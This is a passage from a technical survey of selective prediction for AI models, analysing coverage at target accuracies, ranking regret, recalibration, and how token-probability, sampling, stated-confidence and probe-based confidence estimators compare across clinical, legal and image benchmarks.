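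If the model's accuracy p is 0.6 and the target is 90%, the system must accept correct answers at six times the rate it accepts wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.75, this requires a threshold of 1.90, at which the system accepts 17.2% of correct answers and 2.9% of wrong ones. Coverage is then 0.6 × 0.172 + 0.4 × 0.029, or about 11% of cases. With an AUROC of 0.90, the threshold falls to 1.15, the system accepts 74% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones, and coverage rises to about 50%.

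| Target accuracy | Coverage with AUROC 0.75 | with AUROC 0.90 | Hindsight ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 42% | 69% | 75% |
| 90% | 11% | 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 2% | 34% | 63% |
| 99% | under 0.01% | 9% | 61% |

As the target rises from 90% to 99%, the hindsight ceiling hardly changes, but coverage falls from 50% to 9% with the better score and to almost zero with the weaker one. Under strict tolerances, coverage therefore depends far more on the quality of the ranking than on the ceiling.

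These figures are illustrative, because real scores need not follow bell curves, and scores with the same AUROC can behave very differently. For example, with p still at 0.6, a score might rank half of the correct answers above everything else and tie all the remaining cases. Its AUROC would be 0.75. The model could then answer 30% of cases without error, and adding a few of the tied cases at random would raise coverage to 36% at a 90% accuracy target.

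A score that places half of the wrong answers below everything else and ties the rest also has an AUROC of 0.75. Filtering out those wrong answers raises accuracy to 0.6/0.8, or 75%, and no threshold raises it further. At a 75% target the score covers 80% of cases, the most the ceiling allows, but at a 90% target it covers none. A developer who can tolerate few errors needs a score that identifies safe answers, and AUROC doesn't distinguish such a score from one that identifies only obvious failures.

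### Splitting the shortfall in two

A real curve lies below the hindsight ceiling for two reasons, and at any coverage they add up exactly:

hindsight ceiling − achieved accuracy = (hindsight ceiling − attainable ceiling) + (attainable ceiling − achieved accuracy)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to errors that nobody could have foreseen from the available information. The second is the *ranking regret*, the accuracy lost because the score puts cases in the wrong order.

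In the earlier example, the model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half its cases and a 0.5 chance on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 70%. At 50% coverage, the hindsight ceiling is 100% and the attainable ceiling is 90%. If a confidence score selects four fifths of the answered cases from the easier half and one fifth from the harder half, accuracy on those cases is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. This is 18 points below the hindsight ceiling, of which 10 are unattainable without hindsight and 8 are ranking regret. The score raises accuracy by 12 points, which is 40% of the 30-point gain possible with hindsight and 60% of the 20-point gain possible without it.

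If the score is the only information about each case, the bell-curve example has no ranking regret. The ratio p_c/p_w then rises steadily with the score, so the score already ranks cases in the best possible order. The highest possible coverage at the 90% target would be 11%, and only new information would raise it.

The split is hard to measure because nobody observes q in practice, but a second score for the same answers can put a lower limit on the regret. For the rare-disease retriever of Jiang and colleagues, ranking cases by margin instead of top score raised accuracy at 10% coverage from 45.8% to 81.0%. Both scores come from the same list of candidates, so the attainable ceiling was at least 81%, give or take sampling error. The top score fell 54 points short of 100%, and at least 35 of those points were ranking regret. The other 19 could belong to either part.

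Another way to look for regret is to train a separate program to predict the base model's mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot did this for image classifiers, using the 512 features that a network computes just before its answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the program predicted errors about as well as the network's own confidence did. On CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, it did clearly better than the highest class probability, so the features held information that this probability did not reflect.

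This advantage is in squared error, which also rewards better calibration, so an overconfident score with a perfect ranking would have lost too. But the program also beat confidence scores recalibrated by temperature scaling, so overconfidence probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. When the program finds nothing, the result is weaker evidence, because a larger program or other features might have found something.

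### A bound with five terms

Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall more finely. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they state that the gap between the hindsight ceiling and the real curve is at most the sum of five terms. The first is noise in the data, the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted cases. The second is approximation error, meant to capture how far the actual classifier falls short of the best one. The third is ranking regret, as defined above. The fourth allows for the limited number of test cases, and the fifth covers imperfect training and *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases in use and those in training.

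The bound is wrong as printed. A counterexample is a classifier that always answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question where the chance of "yes" is 0.4 for every case. Its base accuracy is 0.4, so the hindsight ceiling at 40% coverage is 1.0. But all cases look alike, so any selection made without hindsight has an accuracy of 0.4 on average, which is 0.6 below the ceiling.

The best possible classifier would always answer "no" and be wrong 40% of the time, so the noise term is 0.4. The paper defines the approximation term as the average of |η_h − η|, where η is the probability that the true answer is "yes" and η_h is the probability that the classifier is right. For a classifier that always says "yes", η_h equals η, so this term is zero. Ranking regret is also zero because there is nothing to rank. With unlimited test data and no shift, the terms sum to 0.4, which is less than the gap they are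 supposed to bound.

The error is at the start of the proof in the paper's appendix. Because the average of η_h equals the base accuracy, the proof concludes that the share of cases on which the classifier is certain to be right must be at least the base accuracy. In the example, the average is 0.4 and there are no such cases. The step treats the hindsight ceiling and the attainable ceiling as the same curve, but they are the same only when every answer is either certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the same theorem.

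The approximation term also depends on which answer we call "yes". If we swap the names in the example, the same classifier always answers "no" while the chance of "yes" is 0.6, and the term becomes |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2.

We can repair the bound by replacing the term with the classifier's excess error over the best possible rule. In the example, this excess is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under either naming, and the sum is 0.6, equal to the gap. The repaired bound holds in general because noise plus excess error is the total error rate on the accepted cases, and the gap cannot exceed that rate since the ceiling is never above 100%.

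The repaired bound is therefore also weak. It would hold without the ranking term, and it adds little to what a developer already knows from the selective risk. The five terms are still a useful list of things that can go wrong, but they can't be treated as a budget in which each term accounts for its own part of the gap. The exact two-part split is better for dividing up the gap.

### What the experiments found

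The experiments in the two works do not depend on the proof. Rabanser reports E-AURC, the area between the ceiling and the real curve, for three image classifiers on CIFAR-100. He compares the highest class probability, the same score after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which relabels uncertain examples during training), and an ensemble that averages five separately trained networks.

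| Confidence score | E-AURC, small network | E-AURC, ResNet-18 | E-AURC, WideResNet-50 | ECE, small network | ECE, ResNet-18 | ECE, WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.142 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.116 | 0.034 | 0.046 |
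| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 more than halved the E-AURC, a far larger change than any choice of score made on a single network. Moving from ResNet-18 to the much larger WideResNet-50 made almost no difference.

Some of the improvement from larger models is automatic, however, because even a random score's E-AURC falls as base accuracy rises above about 37%. Rabanser and Papernot also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an openly available language model, on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). They report both accuracy and E-AURC, so we can divide by −p ln p to get the share captured in area.

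| Model and test | Base accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC of a random score | Share captured (area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 65% |

The larger model has a smaller gap on both tests, which the paper attributes to its greater capacity. It benefits from a higher ceiling, but its confidence captures no more of the possible gain than the smaller model's does.

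Methods that retrain the model, such as ensembles and self-adaptive training, raise a similar problem because they can change its answers as well as its confidence in them. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023) examines a group of networks designed to learn when to abstain, and attributes their good results to more accurate classifiers rather than to their selection mechanisms.

To study noise in the data, Rabanser and Papernot sorted the MMLU questions by how well human and language-model answers agreed. The smaller Gemma model had an E-AURC of 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. The 0.018 is hard to interpret, because any score has a small E-AURC on questions that the model nearly always gets right. A random score's E-AURC never exceeds 1/e, or 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence captured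 at most 14% of the possible gain. It is less certain how much of this shortfall is due to noise, because questions on which people and language models disagree are also likely to be hard.

Distribution shift also widened the gap. Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs with blur, noise, simulated weather and other effects, and the curve fell further below its ceiling as the corruption became more severe. The gap also widened on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. Each ceiling already accounts for the lower accuracy on shifted data, so the confidence score had become worse at picking out correct answers.

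### What recalibration changes

Temperature scaling cut the small network's ECE from 0.142 to 0.008 in Rabanser's experiment and its E-AURC only from 0.086 to 0.085. On WideResNet-50 the E-AURC rose by 0.001. Halving every score in the ten-case table left the accepted cases unchanged, and the same holds for any strictly increasing function φ of the score s, because the threshold τ simply becomes φ(τ):

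s ≥ τ if and only if φ(s) ≥ φ(τ)

E-AURC and every other measure of ranking therefore stay the same.

Some recalibration methods never reverse the order of two scores but can make them equal. Isotonic regression fits a step function, and histogram binning gives all the scores in a range the same value. A system then has to choose among the tied cases at random. Rabanser and Papernot say that both methods leave the accepted set identical, which is true only if no new ties arise at the threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, they advise against histogram binning because it creates ties. They also advise against vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, because Le-Coz and colleagues found in 2024 that it consistently lowered AUROC. Rabanser's thesis, however, lists vector scaling among the methods that can improve the ranking.

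Temperature scaling can change the order when there are three or more classes. If z₁ is the largest of a network's raw outputs, its confidence at temperature T is

1 / (1 + Σ exp[(zⱼ − z₁)/T])

where the sum runs over the rival classes. With one rival, only the gap between the two outputs matters, and a larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature. With more rivals, two cases can swap places. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one case with outputs −2, −3 and −3 and another with outputs 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the system accepts the first case before the second. At a temperature of 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses. The first case has two moderately close rivals, and both gain when the temperature flattens the probabilities. The second has one very close rival, which had little left to gain, and one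 distant one.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't quite follow, since any pair whose confidences cross between the old temperature and the new one will swap. The stronger evidence is that the measured E-AURC hardly changed. They also cite one earlier study that found calibration can harm abstention and another that found temperature scaling can help it.

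Calibration does help with choosing the threshold. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, a user can apply Chow's rule directly, without collecting labelled cases to find the right cut-off. The average confidence of the released answers also predicts their accuracy. In the ten-case table, the seven answers released at the threshold of 0.72 have an average confidence of 0.857 and the same accuracy. The exact match is luck, since over all ten cases the average confidence is 0.77 and the accuracy is 0.70. When costs change or differ between patients, a user with calibrated scores can move the threshold at once, while a user with scores that only rank well needs new labelled cases.

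Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, measured both effects on medical images. They tested eight openly available vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, on questions about X-rays and other scans. The yes-or-no and open-ended questions came from three public benchmarks. For each question, they estimated confidence from the agreement among 20 sampled answers, and in a separate test they asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

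With agreement as the measure of confidence, all eight models were overconfident by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average confidence of 94.3% but answered 60.5% of questions correctly. Larger models were often more accurate but not reliably better calibrated.

Byun and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which passes every score through an S-shaped curve fitted to answers whose correctness is known. On open-ended questions, the average ECE of the stated percentages fell from 0.419 to 0.042 for the mid-sized models. A stricter version of the measure, which puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, fell from 0.418 to 0.100, so the ECE understates the remaining error. Platt scaling did not change any AUROC, and isotonic regression changed AUROC by about 0.01 at most in the examples they show.

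To change the ranking, Byun and colleagues combined the confidence score with a signal used to detect answers that have no basis in the image. The signal comes from altering the image and checking how the model's output responds. Adding it raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average across the eight models and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. But for LLaVA-NeXT-7B's stated confidence on yes-or-no questions, AUROC fell from 0.558 to 0.547.

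The largest gains could matter a good deal for abstention. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, the AUROC of the sampled confidence rose from 0.643 to 0.750. In the bell-curve illustration, with a base accuracy of 60% and a target of 80%, that improvement would raise coverage from about 9% to 42%, while Platt scaling alone would leave it at about 9%.

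## Which confidence estimators work best, and does that depend on the model?

Recalibration changes confidence scores but barely changes how they rank answers, so choosing better which answers to keep requires a score based on different information. For a language model, that information can come from the probabilities of the words it generates, a confidence level included in its output, the variation among its answers to the same question, or its internal computations. How well each source works varies greatly between models, sometimes from ranking answers well to being almost useless.

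### How each estimator computes its score

A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token it picks. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, their product, 0.405, is the model's probability for that exact wording. Longer answers have lower products simply because they have more factors, so many estimators use an average instead. The average negative log-likelihood is

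−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

which is 0.30 here. Lower values mean more confidence. Another version takes only the least likely token, which gives −ln 0.5, or 0.69. For multiple-choice questions, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, introduced a narrower score that uses only the token for the chosen option, such as "B".

Token probabilities are computed as the model generates its answer, so they require no extra computation, but a service that returns only text does not provide them. They also measure confidence in a particular wording rather than in its meaning. A model may put nearly all its probability on one diagnosis but split it between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

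*Stated confidence* needs only the model's text output. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested a two-step version in which the model answers, then sees the question and its answer again and states how certain it is as a number. This requires one extra query. A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. It needs token probabilities as well as the extra query, but it can produce any value between 0 and 1, whereas stated percentages tend to fall on a few round numbers, which creates ties.

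*Agreement* methods use the fact that a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The system asks perhaps ten times and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven of ten answers mean pneumonia, two mean bronchitis and one means asthma, then H = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

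| Ten sampled answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pneumonia | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7 pneumonia, 3 bronchitis | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 5 pneumonia, 5 bronchitis | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 7 pneumonia, 2 bronchitis, 1 asthma | 0.7 | 0.80 |

Without grouping answers by meaning, ten different wordings of "pneumonia" would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest value possible with ten answers. On multiple-choice questions the system can group answers by option, but with free text another program has to determine which answers mean the same thing.

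The two scores can also disagree. Semantic entropy ranks the five–five split as more certain than the seven–two–one split, although the top answer has less support in the five–five split. Entropy measures how many alternatives the answers are spread across, which is not quite the same as the chance that the chosen answer is right.

Embedding methods use a separate program to turn each sampled answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how far the lists lie from their average, without explicitly grouping the answers. The result depends heavily on that program. When Fazla and colleagues replaced a general-purpose program with one for biomedical text, the AUROC of one embedding score rose from 0.469 to 0.603 on their most accurate model.

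A *probe* works from the model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that it computes on the way to an answer. In its simplest form, a probe takes one such list, h, and computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The developer fits the weights w and b to answers whose correctness is known. A probe therefore needs labelled cases and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. After training it costs almost nothing to run. Some probes use the state just before the model starts to answer, so a system could defer a hard case without generating an answer at all.

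*Ensembles* run several models, or one model on several wordings of the same question, and estimate confidence from the answers' average confidence or how much they disagree. Running five models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Giving the combined answer instead of a single model's also changes the base model, whose accuracy is the baseline for measuring improvement.

| Estimator | Access needed | Cost beyond one answer | Labelled cases for training |
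|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | token probabilities | none | no |
| Stated confidence | text | up to one query | no |
| P(True) | token probabilities | one query | no |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | text | about nine more answers | no |
| Embedding spread | text and a separate encoder | about nine more answers | no |
| Probe | hidden states | very small | yes |
| Ensemble | several models or prompts | one run per member | not always |

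### The best signal in two clinical benchmarks

Testoni and Calixto tested ten openly available language models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven clinical specialties. They compared two token-probability scores, two-step stated confidence, and semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Semantic entropy performed best overall.

They also tried a substitute that takes little compute on two reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. In the text of those steps, they counted the tokens, the questions the model wrote to itself and the occurrences of the word "Wait". They then fitted a linear formula to these counts on 40% of the benchmark questions and tested it on the rest. The table gives the results for the six more common specialties.

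| Estimator | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Counts from the reasoning text | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

Testoni and Calixto conclude that the counts outperform token probabilities and come close to semantic entropy. In AUROC, this is true only for DeepSeek-R1-70B. For s1.1-32B, the counts are no better than the probability of the whole answer, and semantic entropy scores nine points higher. The counts' low ECE is less surprising, since the formula is the only estimator in the table that the researchers fitted to correct and incorrect answers.

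The differences in ranking greatly affect how many cases a model can answer while meeting its target. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 85% of these questions correctly. In the bell-curve illustration, a model with that accuracy and a 95% target could answer about 8% of cases with an AUROC of 0.661 and about 65% with an AUROC of 0.837. That gain may justify generating nine extra answers per question.

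The order was different on medical images. Fazla and colleagues tested eight estimators on 12 vision-language models, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions spread evenly over eight types of image, including X-rays, MRI scans and tissue slides. The probability of the option token was among the best at ranking for 11 of the 12 models. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, its AUROC was 0.720, compared with 0.658 for semantic entropy and 0.612 for the embedding scores.

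Part of the explanation may be that the studies used different tokens. The text benchmark computed confidence from whole long-form answers, in which most tokens have little bearing on whether the diagnosis is right. The image benchmark used only the option letter at the start of each short answer. When Fazla and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead, AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 0.720 to 0.663, about the same as for semantic entropy.

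The option-token score needs only one response in principle, which is partly why Fazla and colleagues recommend it. But they gave every estimator ten sampled responses per question to make the comparison fair, so their figures do not show how well the score works with only one.

Agreement between a model's answers fails as a confidence estimate when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. On MedGemma-4B, a medical model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.508, barely above chance. The model was right on 37% of questions, and its agreement score had a calibration error of 59 points. If that error is all overconfidence, average agreement was about 97%, so agreement varied too little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of semantic entropy ranges from 0.51 on this model to 0.86 on s1.1-32B, although the two models answered different questions.

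No single estimator was the best calibrated in the image benchmark. The option-token score was the best at ranking but among the worst calibrated on several models, including both medical ones. Poor calibration matters little when the score is used only to choose which cases to defer.

### What access to the model's internals adds

Probes did better than prompting in a study of general, medical and financial images. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared eight estimators on five openly available vision-language models. They trained the probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and tested all the estimators on 30,514 questions from seven sources.

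| Estimator | What it uses | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | probability that the answer is true | 0.557 | 0.380 |
| Prompt ensemble | several prompts | 0.600 | 0.185 |
| CCPS | how hidden states react to small disturbances | 0.631 | 0.153 |
| Self-probing | a follow-up question about certainty | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| SAPLMA | a hidden state from the finished answer | 0.729 | 0.122 |
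| InternalInspector | hidden states from all layers | 0.749 | 0.083 |
| P(I Know) | a hidden state before the answer | 0.766 | 0.093 |
| BICR | the same state, with extra training on blank images | 0.786 | 0.071 |

BICR, the researchers' own method, addresses a failure particular to these models, which can answer from the wording of a question while ignoring the image. During training, the researchers ran each question a second time with the image blacked out and penalised the probe if its confidence in a correct answer did not drop. The method doesn't need the blank images after training. Removing the penalty lowered AUROC by 3.3 points.

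The comparison favours probes in two ways. About 41% of the test questions came from the same photograph collection as the training questions. The researchers also pooled all the questions before computing AUROC, so a probe can raise its score by assigning more confidence to questions about kitchens than to harder questions about scans. That would not help a hospital that asks only about scans. Medical images made up 15% of the test set and financial charts 3%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that BICR's advantage in ranking was less consistent on these harder sources, although its advantage in calibration was largest there.

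### Reasoning models in medicine, law and finance

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute when each one runs to thousands of tokens. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) therefore left out agreement methods and looked for estimators that need only one reasoning text. They collected 347,496 such texts from six openly available reasoning models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained the estimators on 10,000 questions from ten datasets and tested them on about 52,000 questions from six others, which covered medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning.

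| Estimator | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each reasoning step with a probe | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Hidden states in sequence | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Hidden states linked as a graph | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Small language model reading the whole text (ETTIN) | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| The same, with the text split into steps (ETTIN-HGA) | 0.670 | 0.148 |

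For practical purposes, ETTIN-HGA was the best estimator for both calibration and ranking, though its ranking was still weak. It had the best ECE, and its AUROC was only 0.002 below that of ETTIN, which ranked best. The paper describes this as a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration, but the AUROC gap is tiny compared with the variation of about 0.03 in ETTIN-HGA's results from one reasoning model to another. Both estimators worked without access to the reasoning model's internals, so its hidden states, at least as these probes used them, added nothing useful beyond the text.

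Performance varies widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one estimator reached an AUROC of about 0.80. On LegalBench, which supplied more than 21,000 questions about legal reasoning, the best AUROC was 0.610. On FinQA, where the models calculate answers from financial data, one of the graph-based probes reached 0.595.

An AUROC of 0.610 is of little use to a legal user. If the base model is right on 60% of questions, then under the bell-curve illustration, a system that answers half of them would be right on about 68% of those it answers. To reach 80% accuracy, it could answer only about 2% of questions, so a law firm would have to review nearly everything itself. A hindsight selector, which knows which answers are correct, could reach 80% accuracy while answering 75% of questions.

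Results on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, were worse still, with most of the trained estimators scoring an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53. These low scores may be due more to errors in the reference answers than to the estimators. The reported measures imply that the reasoning models answered only about 27% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options. In Testoni and Calixto's text benchmark, two reasoning models answered about 85% correctly on a set drawn partly from MedMCQA. If ETTIN's AUROC on MedMCQA was 0.5, its average over the other five datasets was about 0.71, which is a fairer estimate of its performance.

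Stated confidence has a low AUROC but the highest area under the precision–recall curve, 0.696, of the methods that Khanmohammadi and colleagues summarise. This area averages selective accuracy over different shares of correct answers released. The result seems to favour stated confidence, because it suggests that the most confident answers are better than AUROC implies. That would help users with strict tolerances.

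Ties may have inflated that value, however. If software joins the points of this curve with straight lines, a score that is the same for every answer gets 0.80 instead of 0.60 when the base accuracy is 60%. On MedMCQA, a graph-based probe with an AUROC of 0.509, close to chance, has the highest area of all, 0.364, although a useless score should get about 0.27. Something in the calculation therefore seems to inflate the area for scores that do not rank answers, and stated percentages would be affected because they have many ties.

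The benchmark probably understates what a developer working with a single kind of question could achieve. It tested estimators on datasets they had not been trained on, and it excluded the family of estimators that did best in the text benchmark. It also limited reasoning models to 4,096 tokens, which can cut off a long argument before its conclusion.

### When stated confidence gives no usable signal

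When asked about their answers, some recent models completely fail to rank them by how likely they are to be correct. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions on learning, attention, social reasoning and other cognitive skills. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. These two choices were combined into a confidence score from 0 to 3.

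Cacioli screened the confidence of 20 models using a method from clinical psychology, where questionnaires include checks for people who agree with everything or answer carelessly. The screen classed confidence as valid for 14 models, indeterminate for three and invalid for three. The valid group had a mean AUROC of 0.624. When these models answered only the 70% of questions they were most confident about, their accuracy was on average 3.1 points higher than on all questions.

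Two of the invalid models kept nearly all of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6%, and its accuracy was 94% on both the answers it kept and those it withdrew. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned for reasoning withdrew only five of 524 answers. Their AUROCs were 0.522 and 0.518, respectively.

DeepSeek-R1 was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones (AUROC 0.031). It kept only 18% of its answers, and 25% of those were right, compared with 99% of the answers it withdrew. Answering only the 10% of cases with the highest confidence would have reduced its accuracy from 85% to 11%.

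The score ranks answers almost perfectly backwards, so reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.969, far above that of any other model in the study. Such an extreme result suggests that the model misread the instruction or that its choices were recorded incorrectly, and the reversed score might not hold up on other questions. Checking the score on a few dozen labelled cases would make the reversal obvious, but a developer who simply assumed that high confidence meant a better answer would release mostly errors.

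Cacioli ran the screen and measured AUROC on the same questions, so some agreement between them was inevitable. To reduce this problem, he repeated the analysis 1,000 times, screening on a random half of the questions and measuring AUROC on the other half. The valid group had the higher AUROC every time. The test still covers only one set of questions, and the screen and AUROC both measure whether confidence tracks correctness.

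The accuracy gains are less certain than the AUROCs because a score with four levels leaves large groups of tied answers, and Cacioli does not report how these were ordered. Gemma 3 1B had an AUROC of 0.483, slightly worse than chance, yet its accuracy rose by 12.6 points at 50% coverage. Cacioli attributes this to the model's low base accuracy, but a random ordering produces no gain on average at any base accuracy. This gain could have arisen if the tied answers stayed in question order and the earlier questions happened to be easier.

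Ranking also varied by subject within a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall AUROC in the valid group, 0.717. It reached 0.965 on questions about planning and self-control (executive function), but only 0.485 on questions that required it to regulate its own future performance. Cacioli gives results by subject for four valid models, and three of them scored below 0.55 in at least one subject. A confidence score that works on average can therefore still fail on the cases a user cares about.

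### Do more accurate models rank their answers better?

Fazla and colleagues argue that the quality of a confidence score depends mainly on the model's accuracy and only secondarily on the estimator. To check this against their results, the table below lists each model's base accuracy and the AUROC of its best estimator out of eight. The last column gives the share of the ceiling captured, calculated as 2 × AUROC − 1 and measured in area on the generalized risk-coverage curve.

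| Model | Base accuracy | Best AUROC | Share captured (area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.720 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.1% | 0.670 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.642 | 28% |
| LLaVA-OV-8B | 42.8% | 0.636 | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 0.657 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 0.636 | 27% |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 0.562 | 12% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 0.670 | 34% |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 0.578 | 16% |
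| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 35.5% | 0.621 | 24% |
| Molmo-72B | 35.2% | 0.598 | 20% |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 0.551 | 10% |

The correlation between a model's accuracy and its best AUROC is 0.79. Picking the best of eight estimators after the fact slightly inflates every AUROC, but this should affect all the models similarly.

The same pattern appears within individual models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right on 69% of questions about MRI scans, and its confidence estimates were best at ranking right answers above wrong ones there. On endoscopy images and tissue slides, it was right on only 32% to 34% of questions, and no estimator had an AUROC above about 0.60. Of the 96 combinations of model and estimator, 74 had a correlation of at least 0.5 between accuracy and AUROC across the eight image types. Each correlation uses only eight points, so a value below about 0.7 could easily be chance, and 43 of the 96 were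 above that.

Guessing explains part of the link. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or guesses at random. For every three wrong guesses there is on average one lucky one, and even a confidence score that perfectly separates knowledge from guesswork cannot tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Lucky guesses make up (1 − p)/3 of all cases, and each of them beats a wrong answer only half the time, so

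highest possible AUROC = 1 − (1 − p)/(6p)

This gives 0.93 at the model's accuracy on MRI scans and 0.65 at its accuracy on tissue slides. These values are approximate because questions in the benchmark had between two and five options. Still, they show that low accuracy on a multiple-choice test can lower the highest attainable value, which a better estimator could not raise.

When models write free text, lucky guesses are rare, and the link between a model's accuracy and the quality of its confidence estimates can disappear. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the right diagnosis first for only 4.3% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, yet its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.9.

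The table also has clear exceptions. MedGemma-27B and LLaVA-v1.6-34B have almost the same accuracy, but LLaVA's confidence captures nearly three times as much of the possible gain. Within a family, the larger model's confidence usually ranked its answers better, as with Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo, but the larger MedGemma model was more accurate and ranked its answers slightly worse. For Molmo-7B, the option-token score tended to rank answers worse on the types of image where the model was more accurate.

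Text questions provide a stronger counterexample. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model that Testoni and Calixto tested, answered only about 52% of questions correctly in the common specialties, but semantic entropy separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than it did for any other model they compared. s1.1-32B, which answered about 85% correctly, was among the runners-up. Testoni and Calixto suggest that the small model is reliably uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, while some larger models are overconfident in their few errors.

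The small model's better ranking does not make it more useful. In the bell-curve illustration, it could answer only about 24% of questions at a 95% accuracy target even if its AUROC were 0.90, while s1.1-32B could answer about 71% with an AUROC of 0.861. A model that is right 52% of the time can answer at most 55% of questions at that target, and it needs a far more selective score to get near that limit.

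Among highly accurate models, the relationship may reverse. In Cacioli's valid group, where accuracy ranged from 88% to 95%, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is about −0.43, although with only 14 models this could be chance. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 95%, but an AUROC of only 0.539. The models that kept nearly all their answers had the lowest AUROCs, and a four-level score leaves little room to distinguish between those models' answers. A finer scale might have changed the result.

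The ceiling and the share captured are therefore separate in the arithmetic but often linked in practice. The table below uses the bell-curve illustration to show how much each contributes. It gives the selective accuracy at 20% coverage for each pairing of the base accuracies and best AUROCs of Molmo-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. At that coverage, the hindsight ceiling is 100% for both models.

| Base accuracy | With AUROC 0.551 | With AUROC 0.720 |
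|---|---|---|
| 33.9% | 40% | 61% |
| 47.0% | 53% | 74% |

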